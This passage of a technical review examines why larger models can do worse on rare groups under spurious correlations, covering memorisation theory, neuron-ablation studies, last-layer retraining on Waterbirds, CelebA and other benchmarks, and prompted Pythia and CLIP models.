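A higher ratio means that *a* is easier to infer from the spurious numbers than *y* is from the core numbers. In the main simulation, the majority fraction is 90%, and the noise variance is 100 for the core numbers and 1 for the spurious numbers, which gives a ratio of 100. Each class has 1,500 points, of which 150 belong to the minority, so any harm to the minority occurs even though the classes are balanced.

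Averaging the 100 core numbers reduces their noise variance from 100 to 1. The sign of that average matches the label for 84.1% of points, so a classifier that used only the core numbers could have an error of 15.9% on every group. Averaging the spurious numbers identifies the spurious attribute, a, almost without error, but a matches the label for only 90% of points.

Sagawa and colleagues trained the same kind of random-feature model as in their Waterbirds experiment, again weighting the groups equally. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a small model that had not fitted all its training data. In very large models, worst-group error levelled off at about 55%, although average error was lower than in the small ones.

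They then changed the data to find the cause. When they removed the spurious signal by setting its mean to zero, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. Extra size also stopped being harmful at a majority fraction of 50%, where large models did better on the worst group than every small one. When they varied the information ratio by changing only the spurious noise, small models beat large ones on the worst group only if the ratio was at least about 1. Extra size lowered average error in all these settings.

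The simulated groups differ only in how a relates to y, so these tests are strong evidence that the spurious feature caused the harm. They are weaker evidence about real groups, which can also differ in other ways, such as how many of their labels are wrong.

The figure of 55% has a simple interpretation that doesn't depend on memorisation. Given the noise levels, the classifier with the best possible *average* accuracy on these data would combine both features but usually follow the spurious one. Its error would be 7.0% on average and about 54% on the minority, so the large models failed on the minority about as often as this classifier would. This fits the finding that group weights lose their influence in models that fit all their training data. Memorisation explains how such a model can still classify every minority training point correctly.

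### The cost of memorising a point

Random-feature models are hard to analyse, so Sagawa and colleagues built a linear model in which memorisation can be defined exactly. Each example has one core number, one spurious number and N numbers of pure noise, where N is the model size. Each noise number has variance V/N, so the squared length of an example's noise part stays close to V however large N is.

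The model computes a score by multiplying each input by a parameter and adding up the results. When N is very large, the noise parts zᵢ of different examples i are almost perpendicular. Adding c × zᵢ to the noise parameters therefore changes the score of example i by about c × V, but hardly changes any other score. The model has then memorised example i without changing its predictions for new examples.

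Memorisation makes the parameters larger. The change adds about c² × V to their squared norm, which is the sum of their squares. To shift the score of one example by s, c must be s/V, so the cost of memorising it is

c² × V = s² / V

The cost matters because long training without regularisation approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whatever the example weights. In this model, that is the same classifier as the *minimum-norm* solution, which has the smallest squared norm among all those that satisfy

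y × score ≥ 1 for every training example

Sagawa and colleagues compared two extreme ways of meeting this requirement. Their Proposition 1 covers a model that ignores the core feature and gives the spurious feature a parameter of about 1.31. The spurious noise is so small that every spurious value lies within 0.2 of a. For a majority example, y × score is then at least 0.8 × 1.31 = 1.05, which is enough without any memorisation. For a minority example it can be as low as −1.2 × 1.31 = −1.57, so the model must memorise the example and raise this value by about 2.6. With n_min minority examples, the squared norm comes to about

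1.7 + 6.8 × n_min / V

Proposition 2 covers models that ignore the spurious feature. In some examples the core noise is large enough to give the core feature the wrong sign. A larger core parameter makes the scores of those examples worse, so the model has to memorise them. They are a fixed share of all n training examples, in the majority as well as the minority, and the squared norm is therefore at least

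(a constant) × n / V

The norm of a solution that uses the spurious feature grows with the number of minority examples, while the norm of one that uses the core feature grows with the size of the whole dataset. If the minority is a small enough share of the data, the spurious solution has the smaller norm. Without noise features, the model can't memorise examples under either solution, so this comparison doesn't arise.

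### The theorem and its conditions

Theorem 1 extends the argument from the two extremes to every linear classifier that fits the data. The right-hand column shows what each condition means for the smallest dataset that satisfies all of them.

| Condition | For the smallest dataset allowed |
|---|---|
| Majority fraction at least 1 − 1/2001 | 2,000 majority examples for each minority example |
| At least 100 minority examples | 100 minority and 200,000 majority examples |
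| Core noise variance at least 1 | Core feature has the wrong sign in at least 15.9% of examples |
| Spurious noise variance at most 1 / (16 × ln(100 × n_maj)) | At most 0.0037 |
| V at most n_maj / 600² | At most 0.56 |

Here n_maj is the number of majority examples. Under these conditions, once N is large enough, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than the 1/2 expected from guessing randomly between two classes.

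For comparison, the theorem also covers a model with no noise features, trained with equal group weights on unlimited data. When the majority fraction is 1 − 1/2001, the core noise variance is 1 and there is no spurious noise, this model's worst-group error is below 1/4. The actual value is 15.9%, because equal group weights make the spurious feature useless and leave only the core feature.

The limit on V keeps memorisation difficult. If V were very large, a model could easily memorise every example and would not need either feature.

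The theorem proves that increasing model size can do severe harm, but it doesn't show at what size the harm begins, because it only compares N = 0 with values of N above an unspecified threshold. Its conditions are also far stricter than those under which harm appeared in the simulation. The theorem requires 2,000 majority points for each minority point, whereas the simulation used nine. Waterbirds has about 19 majority photographs for each minority one, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

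Sagawa and colleagues compared the linear model with the random-feature simulation and found similar worst-group errors when the models were large, but not when they were very small. With few random features, the simulated models did badly because they could not represent the core signal well, whereas the linear model could use the core feature even at its smallest size. The theorem therefore explains why worst-group accuracy falls in large models, but not why it first rises as very small ones grow.

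### Counting the points to memorise

A simple count illustrates how the majority fraction can change the outcome, though it is not part of the theorem. Suppose there are 3,000 training points and the core noise variance is 1, as in the simulation after averaging. About 15.9% of the points then have a core feature with the wrong sign, so a model that relied on the core feature would have to memorise about 476 points.

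A model that relied on the spurious feature would have to memorise the minority examples. When the majority fraction is 90%, there are 300 of these, and relying on the spurious feature requires less memorisation than relying on the core feature. At 80% there are 600, and the core feature requires less. The two features require equal memorisation at 84.1%.

The same count may explain why discarding data helped in the 2020 experiments. Cutting each of the four groups to 150 points leaves 600 points. (The paper gives this as 10% of the simulated data, but with the main settings it is 20%.) A model that uses the spurious feature must still memorise 300 points, because that feature is now wrong half the time, while a model that uses the core feature must memorise only about 95.

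The count assumes that each memorised point increases the norm by the same amount, and it omits points whose core feature has the right sign but is too weak. It also assumes that a model uses only one of the two features, when the minimum-norm solution can combine them.

CelebA shows how much this last assumption matters. A model that used only gender would label every woman blond and every man non-blond, and would have to memorise 73,016 of the 162,770 training photographs, or 45%. Labelling everyone non-blond would leave only 24,267 to memorise. Gender alone is a very poor shortcut, yet the 2020 experiments found that larger upweighted models did much worse on blond men. The models more likely combined gender with hair colour, for example by requiring stronger evidence of blond hair in a man than in a woman. The general idea of a minimum-norm solution allows this, but simply counting the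 examples to be memorised doesn't describe it.

### Does the theory fit pretrained models with balanced classes?

LaBonte and colleagues found that WGA on Waterbirds kept rising with model size when the classes were suitably balanced. The theory suggests that large models should do badly there even with balanced classes, because balancing changes neither the majority fraction nor how easy the birds are to recognise.

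Pretraining could explain the difference if it reduces the noise in core features, and does so more in larger networks. In the linear model, the core noise stays the same as N grows. A larger pretrained network has more capacity to memorise, but it may also extract a clearer signal from the bird. The table repeats the count for 3,000 points with less core noise.

| Core noise variance | Points to memorise using the core feature | Using the spurious feature, 90% majority | Using the spurious feature, 95% majority |
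|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 476 | 300 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 236 | 300 | 150 |
| 0.25 | 68 | 300 | 150 |

The core feature has the wrong sign in 5% of examples when its noise variance is about 0.37. Below that variance, at a majority fraction of 95%, relying on the core feature requires less memorisation than relying on the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy could therefore rise across a series of pretrained networks that crossed this point, even though each network was better able to memorise than the last.

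This is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is indirect. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on data with balanced backgrounds and got a worst-group accuracy of about 92% on Waterbirds. The network's features were therefore good enough for an error of at most about 8% in every group. That is close to the 5% in the count, but a result from a single model size can't show whether core noise falls as networks grow.

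The 2020 Waterbirds experiment fits the theory more directly. Adding random features to a fixed pretrained network is much like adding noise features in the linear model, so the theory would predict the harm that followed. Finetuning a larger pretrained network may change both the core noise and the capacity to memorise, so worst-group accuracy could rise or fall.

This flexibility is also a weakness, because without a measurement of core noise, the theory can fit a rise on Waterbirds and a slight decline on CivilComments equally well. One could test the theory by training a linear classifier on the frozen features of each pretrained network before finetuning, using data with equal groups. The classifier's error would roughly measure core noise at each model size. If the theory is right, WGA after finetuning should improve most where this error falls fastest relative to the share of minority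 examples.

Sagawa and colleagues also acknowledge that their models use the spurious feature because it is less noisy, whereas a real network might use it because it is simpler. A bird's shape could identify the bird perfectly and still require larger parameters than a patch of blue water. Pretraining might then help by making shape easier to use, without making it less noisy. The two explanations would produce similar trends in worst-group accuracy.

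The theory also assumes a linear classifier and unlimited training, and finetuning may not reach the solution with the smallest parameters. Work on individual neurons, such as *FairDropout* (2025), provides some separate support for the claim that real networks memorise minority examples.

### Theories in which size helps the minority

Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about size. They studied regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. The inputs x have the same distribution in both groups, but the groups follow different rules:

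minority: y = β₀·x + noise

majority: y = β₁·x + noise

The angle between β₀ and β₁ measures how much the rules conflict, from 0° when they point the same way to 180° when they are opposites. Maity and colleagues fitted random-feature models by ordinary ERM and derived the minority error in the limit of very large datasets and models. Beyond the interpolation threshold, adding features reduced the minority error or left it unchanged for every angle and majority share they considered.

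Their abstract says they "show that overparameterization always improves minority group performance", which is stronger than the analysis supports. They proved formulas for the error but inferred the trend with size from plots of those formulas. They began with plain linear regression, where larger models did worse on the minority when the data had little noise. They moved to random features partly because that result disagreed with the experiments by Pham and colleagues. The final model's agreement with those experiments is therefore weaker support than if they had chosen the model independently.

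The comparison is also narrower than the one Sagawa and colleagues made, because it is between models that already fit all their training data and still larger ones. In the 2020 simulation, most of the harm came from moving from small models that could not fit the data to large ones that could. Both results could hold for the same data if error rose with model size until models could fit the data, then levelled off or fell slightly.

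For classification, the two theories differ even less and seem largely to agree. When Maity and colleagues simulated it, larger models did better on the minority if the angle between the majority and minority rules was below 90° and worse if it was above. This fits the 2020 simulation well. The best rule for the majority there adds the core and spurious evidence, each divided by its noise variance, while the best rule for the minority subtracts the spurious evidence. The angle between those rules exceeds 90° exactly when the spurious noise is smaller than the core noise, which means the information ratio is above 1. In the 2020 simulation, small models beat large ones only when that ratio is about 1 or higher. Maity and colleagues do not make this comparison, and it is inexact because the two groups in the 2020 simulation have different input distributions.

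They also found that cutting the majority to the size of the minority usually reduced minority error, most of all when the two groups' rules conflicted strongly. When the rules were similar, cutting the majority could do slightly worse than ERM in very large models, because the discarded examples would have helped the model learn both rules.

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, studied covariate shift, in which the inputs change between training and testing but the rule linking them to the labels stays the same. They proved that the gap in error between an easier and a harder test distribution does not grow as an unregularised random-feature model gets larger beyond the interpolation threshold, provided the change doesn't interact badly with the overall scale of the inputs. Errors on the two distributions also lie on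 a straight line as model size varies, so a larger model that improves on one improves on the other.

If the same were true of rare groups, average accuracy and WGA would rise together. One could regard a rare group as a covariate shift, since a waterbird is still a waterbird on land. But Tripuraneni and colleagues assume the true rule is drawn at random, with no input direction more likely to matter than any other, and their result describes performance averaged over such rules. It doesn't cover the particular case in which one feature has no influence on the label and predicts it only because it is correlated with another feature.

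### A theory in which extra width stops mattering

Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied that case in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, using regression with ordinary ERM. They measured reliance on the spurious feature by replacing the core part of each input with one from an unrelated example, then taking the covariance between the model's output and the original label. If the two still vary together, the model must be using the spurious part. This covariance can't be converted directly into worst-group accuracy.

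They found that a penalty on large parameters can create reliance on a spurious feature. For example, suppose a core feature and a spurious feature each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the label equals the core feature. With unlimited data and no penalty, linear regression gives the core feature a parameter of 1 and the spurious feature 0. With a penalty of 0.05, the parameters are about 0.82 and 0.15. Using both correlated features keeps the parameters smaller overall, which is much the same reason that the minimum-norm solution of Sagawa and colleagues uses the spurious feature.

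Bombari and Mondelli then proved that a very wide random-feature model behaves like linear regression with a penalty, even if the researcher sets none. With 2d inputs, n training examples, p random features and a chosen penalty λ, the effective penalty is

A × 2d/n + B × (2d/p) × λ

where A and B depend only on the non-linear function inside the model. When λ is zero, the second term vanishes and p has no effect. Reliance on the spurious feature therefore persists in very wide models, and making them wider neither increases nor reduces it. When λ is positive, extra width lowers the effective penalty towards the floor set by the first term, which may reduce the reliance somewhat.

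The size of this floor depends on the function. In a simulation with 2,000 examples, tanh, a common function, gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious feature. A nearly linear function gave a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no reliance on that feature.

Of these theories, this one comes closest to matching the flat worst-group results under ERM, such as those of Pham and colleagues on CelebA. It applies only when the random features greatly outnumber the training examples, so it doesn't cover the move from small models to large ones. It also leaves out pretraining and class-balancing.

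*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) suggests that we should not expect a single trend with size. In its theoretical model, minority error can peak at different model sizes, depending on the ratio of input features to training examples and on the share of those features that are core. When there are about as many features as examples, minority error tends to level off at a higher value in large models. Two datasets could therefore have opposite trends over the same range of sizes, even with the same training method.

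## Where in a finetuned network does the worst-group gap arise?

On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, much of the gap seems to arise in the last layer, which predicts a class from the network's features. Retraining only that layer, on data with a better mix of groups, can recover much of the lost worst-group accuracy (WGA). Researchers have also looked for the cause in a few neurons that memorise rare examples, and in how widely each group's features spread. These studies did not compare model sizes, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effect of size.

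### Switching off a few neurons

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for memorisation in a ResNet-50 finetuned on Waterbirds by switching off channels, which the paper calls neurons. Each channel responds to one kind of pattern in the image.

They chose neurons in two ways. The first used gradients to pick, for each group, the one, two or three neurons whose weights most affected the loss on that group. The second used weight size, which gives the same neurons for every group. They then set the chosen weights to zero and measured how much accuracy changed on each group's *training* photographs.

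When they chose by gradient, the largest change was 12.0 points for a minority group and 2.2 points for a majority group. Choosing by weight size gave these changes, in percentage points:

| Neurons removed | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 20.7 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
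| 10 | 4.1 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Accuracy changed most for the minority groups in every row, but these groups are small. A change of 10.7 points corresponds to only six of the 56 waterbirds on land. On CelebA, removing one neuron changed training accuracy by 10.2 points for blond men and by at most 4.9 points for any other group. The influential neurons were spread over many layers, including early ones.

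A large effect on rare groups does not prove memorisation. Many landbirds on water may lie so close to the boundary between the classes that almost any disturbance would change their predicted class. Test photographs provide a partial check, because a disturbance of that kind should affect them about as much as training photographs. Removing three neurons changed accuracy on waterbirds on land by 10.7 points in the training set but only 0.3 points in the test set. However, the same removal changed accuracy on landbirds on water slightly more in the test set than in the training set.

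The stable test accuracy supports the idea that these neurons memorise training photographs, but it weakens the claim that they cause the gap. If they caused it, removing them should have improved the network's accuracy on new photographs from the rare groups.

The network had also memorised less than this explanation needs:

| | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 97.3% | 47.8% | 49.5 points |
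| Test accuracy | 97.0% | 35.7% | 61.3 points |

About four fifths of the test gap was already there on the training photographs, and memorisation cannot explain that part.

The researchers then tried to counteract memorisation with further training. They copied the finetuned network, removed the top 0.01% of neurons from the copy, and trained the full network to produce features similar to the copy's for the same photograph. ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy rose from 64.0% to 80.9% on Waterbirds and from 47.0% to 57.8% on CelebA. For ViT-Small, a vision transformer of similar size, it rose from 52.7% to 76.5% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 56.7% on CelebA.

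These gains are large, but the extra training changed more than the memorising neurons. On Waterbirds, replacing the squared-error part of the loss with the usual cross-entropy loss cut the gain from 16.9 points to 7.3. A run with the same extra training but no neurons removed would show how much of the gain depends on removing them.

### Neurons tied to single photographs

*FairDropout* (2025) finetuned a ResNet-50 on CelebA and took 100 training photographs of blond men and 100 from the other groups. For each photograph, it removed neurons until the predicted class flipped, choosing neurons that mattered for that photograph but not for a random batch of others.

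Predictions for blond men flipped after considerably fewer neurons were removed. Removing these neurons also lowered WGA on the training set less than removing the neurons found for other groups did. This suggests that the neurons mattered more for classifying individual photographs than for classifying blond men in general.

The researchers then removed each blond man's neurons in turn and measured WGA on the test set, which rose in about 75% of cases. This is more direct evidence that memorisation does harm, because the removal helped with new photographs. But they report this test only for the neurons of blond men. Removing neurons that support a "non-blond" prediction might also raise accuracy on blond men by making the network predict "blond" more often. Repeating the test with neurons from other groups, or with random neurons, could rule this out. The 100 results also come from one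 network and the same test photographs, so they are far from independent.

In the experiment by You and colleagues, by contrast, test accuracy hardly changed. The experiments used different datasets and examined different neurons. A search that limits the effect on other photographs will find neurons with a narrow role, whereas a search for the largest weights may find neurons useful for many photographs.

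The researchers also built FairDropout, a layer that confines memorisation to certain neurons during training. It leaves some neurons on for every example and assigns each example a fixed random subset of the rest. At test time, it switches off all these example-specific neurons. On CelebA, the trained network's WGA was about 45% with those neurons on and about 80% with them off. Memorisation can therefore greatly lower WGA in a network trained to separate it, though an ordinary network may not separate it so cleanly.

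Neither study measured how memorisation changes with model size. You et al. used ResNet-50 and ViT-Small, and the tracing in *FairDropout* used only ResNet-50. Neither study compared models trained with and without a given example, as Feldman's definition of memorisation requires. Both measured how easily a correct prediction becomes wrong, which is a reasonable sign of memorisation but not the same thing.

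### How widely each group's features spread

LaBonte and colleagues looked at the features that reach the last layer. Each example has a feature vector z, a list of numbers. For a group g with n examples and mean feature vector m, the covariance matrix is

Σ = (1/n) × [(z₁ − m)(z₁ − m)ᵀ + … + (zₙ − m)(zₙ − m)ᵀ]

The eigenvalues of this matrix, together called its spectrum, give the variance of the features along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest, λ₁, is the variance in the direction where the group spreads most. For each class, they computed the ratio

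ρ = λ₁ of the minority group / λ₁ of the majority group

If the top eigenvalue were 3 for waterbirds on land and 2 for waterbirds on water, the ratio would be 1.5. A high ratio could matter because a widely spread group is harder to keep on one side of a decision boundary.

They measured the ratio after finetuning with the best balancing method for each dataset, in three runs. The four datasets have nine classes in total, so there are 27 ratios, and all but one were at least 1. The exception came from one run, for the non-blond class in CelebA, whose two groups are almost the same size.

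Minority groups have larger eigenvalues than majority groups only when both are in the same class. In CivilComments, toxic comments that mention an identity are the majority group in their class, yet they had larger eigenvalues than the minority group among non-toxic comments. The group with the largest eigenvalue overall was always a minority group, but it did not always have the lowest accuracy.

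In 9 of 12 runs, the class with the highest ratio also had the largest difference in test accuracy between its groups. The two matched in every run on CelebA and CivilComments, in two of three on Waterbirds and in one of three on MultiNLI. Random guessing would give between five and six matches. Runs on the same dataset tend to give similar results, so this is closer to four independent observations than to twelve.

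This is a correlation, because the researchers measured the spread in finished networks and did not change it directly. Causation could run the other way, since a network that learns little about what waterbirds on land have in common may leave their features spread out. On Waterbirds, the choice of balancing method changed the eigenvalues considerably, and subsetting, which had the lowest WGA, changed them most. But subsetting also removes most of the landbirds, so the change in WGA need not come from the spread.

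Group size could also produce part of the pattern. In a small sample, the largest measured eigenvalue tends to be too high. For d independent features with a true variance of 1, it is about

(1 + √(d/n))²

With 640 such features, that is about 19 for the smaller waterbird group (56 examples) and about 3 for the larger one (1,057 examples). The ratio would therefore be about 6 even if both groups had the same true spread. Real features are much less uniform, which reduces the bias. The bias should also matter much less on CivilComments, where every group has more than 12,000 comments. A simple check would be to randomly subsample the majority group to the size of the minority group before computing the ratio.

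LaBonte and colleagues say only that the imbalance "may" worsen group disparities. Zhang later described it as revealing "deeper geometric causes", which goes beyond the evidence. The measurements also cover only one model size in each family, ConvNeXt-V2 Nano (15.0 million parameters) and BERT Small (28.8 million).

### Retraining only the last layer

A network can have good features and still use them badly. Suppose two of its features measure how much a bird looks like a waterbird and how much water is behind it. The last layer computes something like

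score = u × bird + v × background

If v is large, the network will misclassify many waterbirds on land, even though the information needed to classify them is available. Last-layer retraining keeps the rest of the network fixed, discards the old values of u and v, and fits new ones on held-out data. If the held-out data contain equally many examples from every group, the background no longer predicts the label, and the new v should be close to zero.

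Earlier work, including LaBonte et al. (2023), seemed to show that last-layer retraining helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues set out to explain this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). They used ResNet-50 for images and BERT Base for text, and repeated the image experiments with Swin-Tiny, a transformer about the same size as ResNet-50.

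#### Neural collapse

Their initial hypothesis was neural collapse, in which the features of a class's training examples converge towards the class mean. The majority group would largely determine that mean and the last layer fitted to it. Features of held-out examples do not collapse, so a last layer retrained on them might find a wide-margin boundary that treats the rare groups better.

They measured collapse as the spread within classes relative to the spread between them:

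(1/number of classes) × trace(W × B⁺)

Here W is the covariance within classes, B is the covariance between class means, and B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of B. Full collapse would bring this number to zero. Calculating it exactly for ResNet-50 would need 150 gibibytes of memory, so the trace was estimated from a few random vectors.

The number fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even when Hill and colleagues trained for more than three times the usual number of steps. It was also similar on training and held-out data. The results did not support the wide-margin part of their hypothesis either, and they rejected the hypothesis. After ten times the usual number of steps, the retrained layer had still not reached the maximum-margin classifier, and a group's smallest margin was at best moderately correlated with its test accuracy.

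#### Group balance

They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training data and the held-out data, keeping the classes equal and the total amount of data constant. Retraining significantly outperformed ordinary training on all the data only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data. With the original group proportions and no class-balancing, retraining either lowered WGA or changed it by no more than one standard deviation on all four datasets.

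The setup of the 2023 experiments therefore explains the earlier gains more simply. The experiments started from networks trained with class upsampling, a poor choice for CelebA and CivilComments, which left more room to improve. For Waterbirds, the held-out data had an even mix of backgrounds.

This result is also evidence against memorisation as the main reason the last layer relies on the spurious feature. If memorised training examples had distorted that layer, refitting it to unseen examples should have helped even with the same mix of groups, but it did not. A layer fitted to unbalanced data seems to rely on the background simply because the background predicts the label in that data. The evidence is weaker on Waterbirds, where the held-out data had only about 11 waterbirds on land, too few to reveal a modest benefit.

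#### Repairing a collapsed network

Retraining the last layer with balanced classes could also restore worst-group accuracy (WGA) after it had collapsed under upsampling or upweighting. On CelebA, upweighting gave very low WGA, but retraining the last layer brought it within one standard deviation of the best result from class-balanced training. The network evidently still had usable features after the collapse, so the low WGA on CelebA was probably due mostly to the last layer.

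Hill and colleagues also plotted average accuracy on *test* data, which the 2024 size experiments did not. At this one model size, average test accuracy was nearly the same for every balancing method, even where worst-group accuracy differed widely.

### The answer depends on the dataset

*FairDropout* compares last-layer retraining, the FairDropout layer, and the two combined. It uses ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and selects settings by worst-class accuracy.

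| Dataset | WGA with ordinary training | Last layer retrained | FairDropout | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 57.6% | 89.0% | 77.8% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 69.1% | 73.7% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 63.8% | 70.3% | 71.8% |

On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer produces almost all of the gain, and FairDropout adds less than one point. As in the 2023 experiment, the ResNet-50 features separate the birds well and the backgrounds in the held-out data are evenly mixed, which favours retraining. On CelebA, retraining balanced only the classes, so 73.7% is probably lower than the features would allow.

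On MultiNLI, retraining lowered WGA. Hill and colleagues also found that ordinary training beat every form of class-balanced retraining on this dataset, and that WGA fell as the held-out groups approached equal size. Reweighting existing features seems to help little on sentences with a negation, so BERT's features may not represent these sentences well enough. FairDropout appears to help, but its 3.9-point gain is uncertain because the standard deviation over three runs was more than 2 points for both FairDropout and the method it was compared with.

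### What would this mean for larger models?

If memorising neurons cause the gap, larger networks could do worse on rare groups, because they have more neurons that can memorise individual examples. The difference between training and test accuracy on these groups would then grow with size. Repeating the tracing on ResNets from 18 to 152 layers would test this if each network first reached the same training accuracy on the rare groups. On Waterbirds, WGA rose with size in suitably class-balanced models, so any harm from added memorisation must have been smaller than the benefits of size.

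If the spread of features matters, the ratio ρ should fall with size where WGA rises, as on Waterbirds, and rise with size where WGA falls, as on CivilComments under upsampling. LaBonte and colleagues had already trained models of every size for their main experiments, so computing the ratio for each would take little extra work. Without those ratios, we can't use spectral imbalance to predict whether larger models will do better or worse.

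Last-layer retraining offers the clearest way to separate the effects of size. For any model, one can split the worst-group error roughly in two:

lost in the last layer = WGA after group-balanced retraining − WGA before

lost in the features = 100% − WGA after group-balanced retraining

For the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the table, these are 31.4 and 11.0 points, though some of the 11.0 points may come from wrong labels. A larger model could lose less in its features and more in its last layer, and its WGA would show only the net effect. The decline with size under upsampling on CivilComments might be an example, since class-balanced retraining also restored BERT Base's WGA on that dataset.

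LaBonte and colleagues' last-layer runs on Waterbirds suggest that larger ResNets start with better features, but finetuning could improve or damage them. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that no substantial theory explains why ordinary training should learn core features at all.

Retraining the last layer of each finetuned model on group-balanced data would largely show how much of the worst-group gap comes from the features and how much from the last layer. If the part from the features shrank with model size, a larger model would be the better starting point for anyone able to collect a small group-balanced dataset, even if its worst-group accuracy before retraining were lower.

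## Do larger language and vision-language models show the same pattern?

No published study appears to have repeated the experiments of LaBonte and colleagues on much larger models, though one could have gone unnoticed. A direct test would finetune models of several sizes above about 110 million parameters, balance the classes and report WGA at each size. Models with billions of parameters still learn spurious correlations, and the available comparisons between sizes show no consistent trend.

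Three studies come closest to answering this question. *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) used the familiar datasets but mostly prompted models instead of finetuning them. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) finetuned language models on data with planted spurious patterns. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared three sizes of a language model that its developers had finetuned on the same data.

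| | Parameters | Finetuned? | Classes balanced? | WGA by size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setlur and colleagues | 70 million to 12 billion (Pythia), about 150 to 430 million (CLIP) | No, apart from a linear classifier on fixed features | No, but the linear classifier used group labels | Gap between average accuracy and WGA for prompts, WGA for the linear classifier |
| Shuieh and colleagues | 3, 8 and 70 billion | Yes | No classes to balance | No, only overall task accuracy |
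| Murray and colleagues | 8, 70 and 405 billion | Yes | No classes to balance | No, only how often a prompt feature triggers a behaviour |

### Prompting did not close the gap

Zero-shot classification means getting a label from a model without giving it any labelled examples. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, can classify a bird as a waterbird or a landbird by comparing its photograph with a caption for each. A language model can label a comment as toxic or non-toxic in response to a prompt.

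Setlur and colleagues tested eight sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, on CivilComments and MultiNLI, and three CLIP models on Waterbirds. As the models and their pretraining datasets grew, the gap between average accuracy and WGA stayed the same or widened. The abstract says that performance "remains unchanged" with scale, but a constant gap doesn't mean a constant WGA. If average accuracy rose from 75% to 85% and the gap stayed at 25 points, WGA would rise from 50% to 60%. *AGRO* found this pattern in finetuned models. The zero-shot plots are therefore evidence that size helped rare groups no more than common ones, but it may still have helped them.

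The CLIP series also includes only one real increase in model size, the step to ViT-L/14. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have almost the same number of parameters and differ mainly in how finely they divide the image.

For few-shot classification, the researchers put 128 labelled examples in the prompt. This raised average accuracy, but worst-group accuracy hardly changed on CivilComments and fell on MultiNLI. They did not break these results down by model size, so the few-shot part of the claim about scale has much less support.

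Prompting leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so it is a poor substitute for finetuning. Without a finetuning set, there is nothing to memorise, no interpolation threshold to cross and no class weights to balance. Any reliance on the background must come from pretraining. Results also depend on the wording of the prompt. Telling the model to ignore the spurious feature raised WGA on CelebA from 77.7% to 86.7%, but lowered it on CivilComments from 59.3% to 52.8%.

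Setlur and colleagues also conclude that zero-shot models do no better than ordinary ERM classifiers. Their own figures are more mixed:

| Dataset | Zero-shot average | Zero-shot WGA | ERM average | ERM WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.0% | 59.4% | 98.8% | 70.7% |
| CelebA | 81.1% | 77.7% | 95.0% | 54.8% |
| CivilComments | 85.8% | 59.3% | 92.4% | 61.4% |
| MultiNLI | 84.8% | 76.5% | 87.7% | 67.3% |

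Zero-shot WGA was 23 points higher than ERM WGA on CelebA and 9 points higher on MultiNLI. The text results compare different models, Llama 2 for zero-shot and a classifier on top of a finetuned RoBERTa for ERM. The CelebA row may not match other CelebA results, because the paper describes the task as predicting gender, with hair colour as the spurious feature.

To explain the gap in CLIP, the researchers analysed a simplified linear model. If waterbirds and water nearly always appear together in pretraining, captions about either one match almost the same images. Pretraining then gives the two captions nearly identical features, so the model confuses a question about the bird with one about the background. In this analysis, even unlimited data of the same kind wouldn't help. CLIP did identify the background much more reliably than the bird, with a WGA of 90.6% on Waterbirds backgrounds.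 But the theory predicts that it will do worse than chance on the worst group of birds, and it didn't. The analysis also doesn't cover Pythia, which learns from text alone.

### Better features in larger models

Setlur and colleagues got more encouraging results when they used group DRO to train a linear classifier on CLIP's fixed features. Both average accuracy and WGA rose with model size on Waterbirds and CelebA. The larger CLIP model therefore seems to have better features for the rare groups, even though prompts don't make full use of them. This fits the idea that pretraining explains much of the benefit of size in smaller networks. It doesn't show what class-balanced finetuning would do, because class-balancing, unlike group DRO, doesn't penalise a classifier for relying on the background.

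Larger models may still use the wrong part of an image. *$A^2$* (2026) used DINOv2, a family of image models pretrained without labels. It chose crops using the attention of a 21-million-parameter model, then classified the crops with features from a model of about 1.1 billion parameters. On three of five benchmarks, this gave higher worst-group accuracy than classifying the whole image with the large model's features.

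*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) provides evidence that size can help common groups more than rare ones. It used UrbanCars, a set of car images in which the background and a nearby object can each suggest the wrong type of car. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues agreed with the label, but only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. Both correlations are positive, so larger models did not tend to do worse on the hardest group. The amount of training data was correlated with accuracy in every group. The models came from different families, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern.

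### Language models finetuned on spurious patterns

Shuieh and colleagues started with Llama models that could already follow instructions, and trained each size by three methods:

- Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a given response.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label on each response saying whether it is desirable.

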